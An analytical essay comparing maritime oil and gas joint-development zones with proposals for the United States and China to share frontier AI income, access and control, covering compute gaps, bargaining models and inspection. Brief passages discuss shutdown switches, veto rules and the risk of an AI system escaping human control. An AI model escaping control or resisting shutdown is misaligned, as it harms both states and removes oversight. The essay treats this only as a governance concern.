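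Income is easier to divide than control in both maritime zones and AI projects. Malaysia and Thailand split gas revenue by a simple formula, but each can veto a new contract. Forethought's proposed AGI project could likewise divide profits by percentage, but sharing control would require special majorities, encrypted weights and shutdown switches. These safeguards protect the weaker partners but also let them stop the project during an unrelated quarrel. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, though close allies, left two shared oilfields idle for about five years. The AGI project would have nine founders, and any of them could cause a similar shutdown if each could use the switches alone.

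Nobody knows how valuable frontier AI will be, which can help or hinder a deal. Partners in a joint zone often find it easier to agree before they know where the oil is. But uncertainty can also weaken a government's interest, as may have happened in Japan after seven disappointing wells in the zone it shares with South Korea. Forethought expects American leaders to make much larger concessions if they believe that AI could soon improve itself rapidly than if they see it as another invention like electricity. It considers the second view more likely.

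A percentage share suits this uncertainty better than a fixed payment. The Malaysian–Thai formula applies to a discovery of any size. Ten per cent of AI profits would likewise be worth 10 if the total were 100 and 1,000 if it were 10,000, whereas a fixed deposit of 50 would hardly matter at the larger total. However, the leader's incentive to stop paying would grow in proportion to the profits.

Governments would also face domestic opposition to sharing with an enemy. Anutin Charnvirakul defended Thailand's memorandum with Cambodia in 2024, then won an election after his party promised to cancel it. The American debate about AI has a similar tone. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes any share for China sound like a partial defeat. Patell and Guest expect critics to call their proposals a concession to adversaries. They answer that avoiding a war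 is in the United States' own interest, and that the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability during the Cold War. Philippine supporters of joint exploration can also appeal to the national interest, but have not yet secured a deal with China.

Any agreement would leave some states out. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia's plan to develop Durra together gave Iran two opponents instead of one. Forethought's project could do the same to China on a much larger scale if China stayed outside it. A laboratory shared by the United States and China would address that rivalry but exclude Russia, another nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models.

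## Where frontier AI differs from an oilfield

States could share the income that frontier AI companies earn, access to their AI systems, or control over what the companies build and how people use it. Partners in a joint development zone share income and some control. Access matters little to them, because a state that takes its half of the gas instead of the money can burn it only once. With AI, access may be the most valuable of the three. A difference between AI and oil can therefore make one kind of sharing unworkable without affecting another.

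### Neither rival is waiting for the other

Disputed oil mostly stays in the ground because companies will not risk money on seabed that a second state claims. Rivalry has not deterred investment in AI in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some US$670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 per cent of the country's economic output. So the premise that the prize is worth much more in peace than in dispute is only partly true of AI. A war could wreck data centres and chip factories, but short of war the rivals can earn a great deal from AI without any agreement.

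The premise that neither state can get the full value alone is weaker still. The United States leads, though estimates of the lead vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged China's DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University figure of 2.7 per cent for the difference in performance, which makes the gap look nearly closed. These estimates can all be right, because a small difference in test scores may take months of work to close.

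The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to compare Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They estimate that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Colossus 2 has about 14 times more. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing single sites may exaggerate the national difference. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total US capacity at roughly seven times China's.

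The United States and China can each build advanced AI without the other's consent. Timor-Leste could delay Greater Sunrise by withholding its signature, but American laboratories don't need China's signature. This difference weakens the case for income sharing most. A state that cannot produce without its partner has a commercial reason to pay it. The United States would be paying China only to make a war or a reckless race less likely, which is much harder to defend to voters.

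Chips create some dependence, but mostly of China on the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay by a group that writes scenarios about AI, notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. The United States could therefore punish China by cutting off chips if China broke an agreement. China would need a similar hold over the United States to protect its own share.

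### No median line to fall back on

Two states that dispute the seabed both have a claim under the law of the sea, and the median line gives each a rough idea of what a court would award. No rule of international law gives China or the United States a claim to the other's AI models. If talks failed, each side would have only what it could gain by racing, spying or fighting.

This also removes the obvious starting point for dividing shares. Malaysia and Thailand could settle on equal shares in an evening because both claimed all of the same area. If the United States and China divided AI according to the computing power each brought, China would get about an eighth, based on Wang's figures. China could reply that its models are only months behind and demand nearly half. The states would have no legal principle for choosing between the two measures.

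A government that accepts joint development at sea may seem to concede that its neighbour has rights there, which is much of the trouble between China and the Philippines. Because China has no legal claim to American AI companies, it could take a percentage of their profits without conceding anything about territory. The lack of a claim therefore hinders income sharing least, since a treaty can provide for payments without deciding who owns what. It hinders shared control more, because a government would have to give a rival power over companies on its own soil.

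### A partner that can leave with a copy

A state that seized a gas platform would have to run it in the same place, within reach of its former partner's navy, and probably send the gas through the same pipeline. Model weights are computer files, so a partner that had them could copy them, leave the project and run the model elsewhere, and its researchers would keep what they had learned. The premise that an attacker loses its share is therefore doubtful once the states share access. In the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, each country would already have its own version of the latest model when a dispute began.

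The state that left would lose access to later models. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024 on its index, which combines many tests. At that pace, a copied model that never improved would fall 8 points behind in about seven months, a gap Epoch AI likens to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the state that took it would keep improving it, so the penalty for leaving depends on how well that state can do research alone.

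Supporters of sharing can answer that a copy of the weights does not include the chips needed to run it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American weights and research secrets but never fully catches up, because it has too little computing power. A scenario is weak evidence, but the point about chips is sound. If the partnership broke down, both countries would keep the model, but the United States would have most of the computing power and China could run the model only on a limited scale. The United States would therefore have less to fear from a breakdown.

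Putting some of the chips out of the leader's reach would make the penalties more equal, and several of the proposals include a version of this. Chips are impossible to copy and hard to move in large numbers, which makes a data centre more like a gas platform than a model is.

A government can share income from AI without sharing a model's weights. It could pay a rival a percentage of AI revenue, which would leak no capability, or let the rival's citizens use a model over the internet while keeping the weights at home. Internet access leaks some capability, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The American AI company Anthropic wants its government to disrupt Chinese efforts to do this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but the leak is real enough that internet access is only partly safer than handing over a copy of the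 weights.

### When secret use closes the range of peaceful deals

Gas income barely changes the balance of power, and a navy bought with it would take years to build, in full view of rivals. In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, when extra territory has only a small effect on the odds of winning a war, almost any starting point leads to a stable division. Shared gas is probably such a case.

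AI may have a much larger effect than an oilfield. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state a decisive advantage, because that state would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. But they think the fear of such an advantage could be enough to cause a war. They cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

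Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce, which would make it more like oil. But the same system could design both medicines and weapons. States that share a gas field can see each other's new warships, and in Fearon's model both states always know the odds of winning a war. Secret use of a shared AI system would remove that knowledge.

In the invented example from earlier, the oilfield was worth 100 and war cost each state 25. After those costs, fighting was worth 17 to state A and 3 to state B, so both preferred peace if B's share of the field was between 3 and 83.

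Now suppose that the asset is a shared AI system, and that A can secretly use it to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. A could then take everything, and B would still do better to give in than to fight. Let q be the chance, in B's estimation, that A will do this. A promised share of s is then worth (1 − q)s to B, which prefers the deal to an immediate attack only if

(1 − q)s > 3

As B grows more suspicious, it needs a larger share to make the deal worthwhile, but A will still not promise more than 83 if it means to keep its word. No share can satisfy both once q exceeds 1 − 3/83, or about 96 per cent. With war this damaging, B would accept a partner it thought 90 per cent likely to cheat, as long as B's share was above 30.

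The result changes if war is cheap. If it costs each side only 5, fighting is worth 23 to B today and 2 after secret use. A will promise B no more than 63, and would have to leave it at least 2 after cheating. B's condition becomes

(1 − q)s + 2q > 23

and the range closes when q reaches about 66 per cent.

| B's estimate of the chance of secret use | Shares for B that both accept if war costs each side 25 | Shares for B that both accept if war costs each side 5 |
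|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 to 83 | 23 to 63 |
| 25% | 4 to 83 | 30 to 63 |
| 50% | 6 to 83 | 44 to 63 |
| 75% | 12 to 83 | None |
| 97% | None | None |

*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a formal study of rising and declining states, likewise concludes that a preventive war of this kind can be averted only if war would do the declining side enough harm. Open war between nuclear powers would be ruinous, which should keep the range wide. But B's leaders might expect a deniable cyberattack on a data centre to do them little harm, in which case the right-hand column would apply to their decision.

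The example also assumes that B can lose only its share, but a rival with overwhelming AI might threaten B's independence too. Suppose that B would count losing its independence as a further loss of 100, and that attacking A's data centres today would not put that independence at risk. Even with war costs of 25, the range would then close when q reached about 44 per cent, so B would give up on the deal while still thinking that A would probably keep its word.

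A generous offer does not solve the problem, because a state that plans to cheat can promise 83 as easily as 30. Patell and Guest make the same point about money spent up front to show good intentions. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it will spend at least as much to appear harmless. Intentions can also change, since a new government might inherit the advantage, or the existing one might grow more ambitious once domination became possible.

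This difference weakens income sharing the most. Income sharing works well despite copying, but B would receive only money while A continued to gain military strength from the system. Equal access would be more reassuring because both sides would grow stronger together, provided that neither used the system much better or hid a superior one. Shared control addresses the problem directly by requiring B's consent to dangerous uses, but it works only if B can find out what A is doing.

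### What inspectors can see

Gas from a joint zone usually leaves through a pipeline, where the partners can meter it. To steal much, a partner would have to build a second well or pipeline, and its neighbour would notice. Some AI development can also be observed from outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site from land clearing in October 2023 to the start of work in its first building in June 2025, without help from Huawei. The analysts counted cooling units on the roofs and could tell that fans were turning from the coloured smears they left in the images.

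Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Inspectors with access to these five companies' records could therefore account for most of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, suggests that inspectors could also use suppliers' documents, security cameras and searches for hidden rooms during construction.

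The remaining uncertainty is large. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, so a partner relying on satellites alone could be wrong about a known site by tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Analysts have yet to map the rest, though it is not necessarily secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden or underwater sites, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites.

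Electricity use may also become less revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what a reactor on a large warship can supply. But the computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, and the world already has some 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The most advanced training will probably need far more power by then, so these efficiency gains would help a state hide a useful system more than a leading one.

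Even perfect knowledge of the chips would not show what people were doing with them. A partner could do weapons research on a system it was entitled to run, and satellite images would not reveal it. Patell and Guest see a further difficulty in inventions with both civilian and military uses. A system that refused every request for a weapon might still produce materials or software that engineers could turn into one.

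Hidden use damages shared access most, because a partner can cheat inside an approved data centre. It also weakens shared control, since a partner can veto only the uses it knows about. Income is easier to check because auditors can compare a company's accounts with its customers' payments, much as the Malaysia–Thailand authority audits its contractors.

Imperfect inspections can still help. Suppose that war would do 5 units of damage to each side and that B sees a 75 per cent chance of secret use, so no share satisfies both. If inspectors could stop two out of three attempts in time, the chance would fall to 25 per cent, and any share for B between 30 and 63 would again suit both sides.

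### Treaties that take longer than the technology

Malaysia and Thailand took eleven years to work out the details of their zone, and the gas was still there when they finished. The record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site would become about eleven times as powerful in the two years China and Japan took to hold their first talks on implementing their 2008 understanding.

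The pace of frontier AI development causes the most trouble for shared control, because owners who need months to agree about a model could find it out of date by the time they do. A promise of access to a named model or a fixed number of chips also loses value as the technology improves, whereas a percentage of income adjusts automatically.

Frontier AI's speed is an advantage for income sharing. Partners in a gas zone may wait decades for income, but AI companies already have paying customers, so a state could start receiving its share within months of signing.

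The premise that both sides expect the arrangement to last is harder to meet with frontier AI. In the earlier example, a state receiving 10 a year from a zone had little reason to keep its word with only two years left. Suppose an AI treaty ran for 50 years, but one partner expected a decisive lead within two. At the same 10 a year, it would receive only 20 in shared income before then, and afterwards it could keep everything. Its partner would have to treat even a new treaty as if it were about to expire, though nobody could say exactly when it would.

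A shift in power might also be temporary. Patell and Guest suggest that a rival may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, in which case it would need reassurance only for the dangerous years, and a short commitment could be enough. The current gap of several months between American and Chinese models makes this plausible, unless AI begins to improve itself so fast that even a few months' lead is decisive.

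### When the shared asset is itself dangerous

An oilfield can leak or catch fire, but it does not act on its own. AI developers still cannot reliably make their systems refuse certain requests, and companies increasingly let those systems carry out long tasks unsupervised. Joint owners of an AI system would therefore have to decide whether it was safe to run as well as who should profit from it.

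That gives shared control a purpose it lacks in a gas zone. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a theoretical paper on AI systems that serve several owners, warns that two countries that cannot agree on what a joint system should do may prefer to build one each. They would then be racing, which would leave less time to make either system safe. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, suggests that technical methods for sharing control could prevent wars over how to use powerful systems. It also identifies a tension between fairness and agreement, because a party will reject a plan that looks bad from its own point of view, however fair the plan is.

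A veto would also affect an AI system differently from an oilfield. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked each other's oil production, the oil stayed in the rock and the two countries lost only time and money. If two states had to agree before anyone could switch off a malfunctioning AI system, a deadlock would leave it running. A safer rule would let either state stop the system and require both to restart it. Rivals could abuse that power in an unrelated quarrel, and a long stoppage could let an outside competitor overtake them. In a gas zone, these risks would be strong reasons to limit vetoes, but the owners of an AI system might accept some needless stoppages to make sure they can stop it when necessary.

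The danger of AI could also give both countries a shared stake. If an AI system escaped human control, it could harm both countries regardless of who built it, and neither could protect itself by leaving the agreement. Even so, Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that both countries are still racing to build more powerful models as debate about the risks revives.

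Sharing income could make AI development safer even if rival states shared neither access nor control. Suppose that rushing out a new system would earn state A 30 but add 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each state 1,000. A's expected loss is 20, so A gains by rushing, even though the two states together expect to lose 40. If A had to give half the income to state B, it would earn only 15 and would do better to wait.

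This works only to the extent that A wants money, because A cannot hand over half of a military advantage as it can half of the money. It also depends on how dangerous A thinks the system is. If A thought that rushing added only half a percentage point to the risk, it would expect to lose 5 and would go ahead to gain 15. B could stop A only if B had a share of control, and a government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to give that power to a more worried rival.
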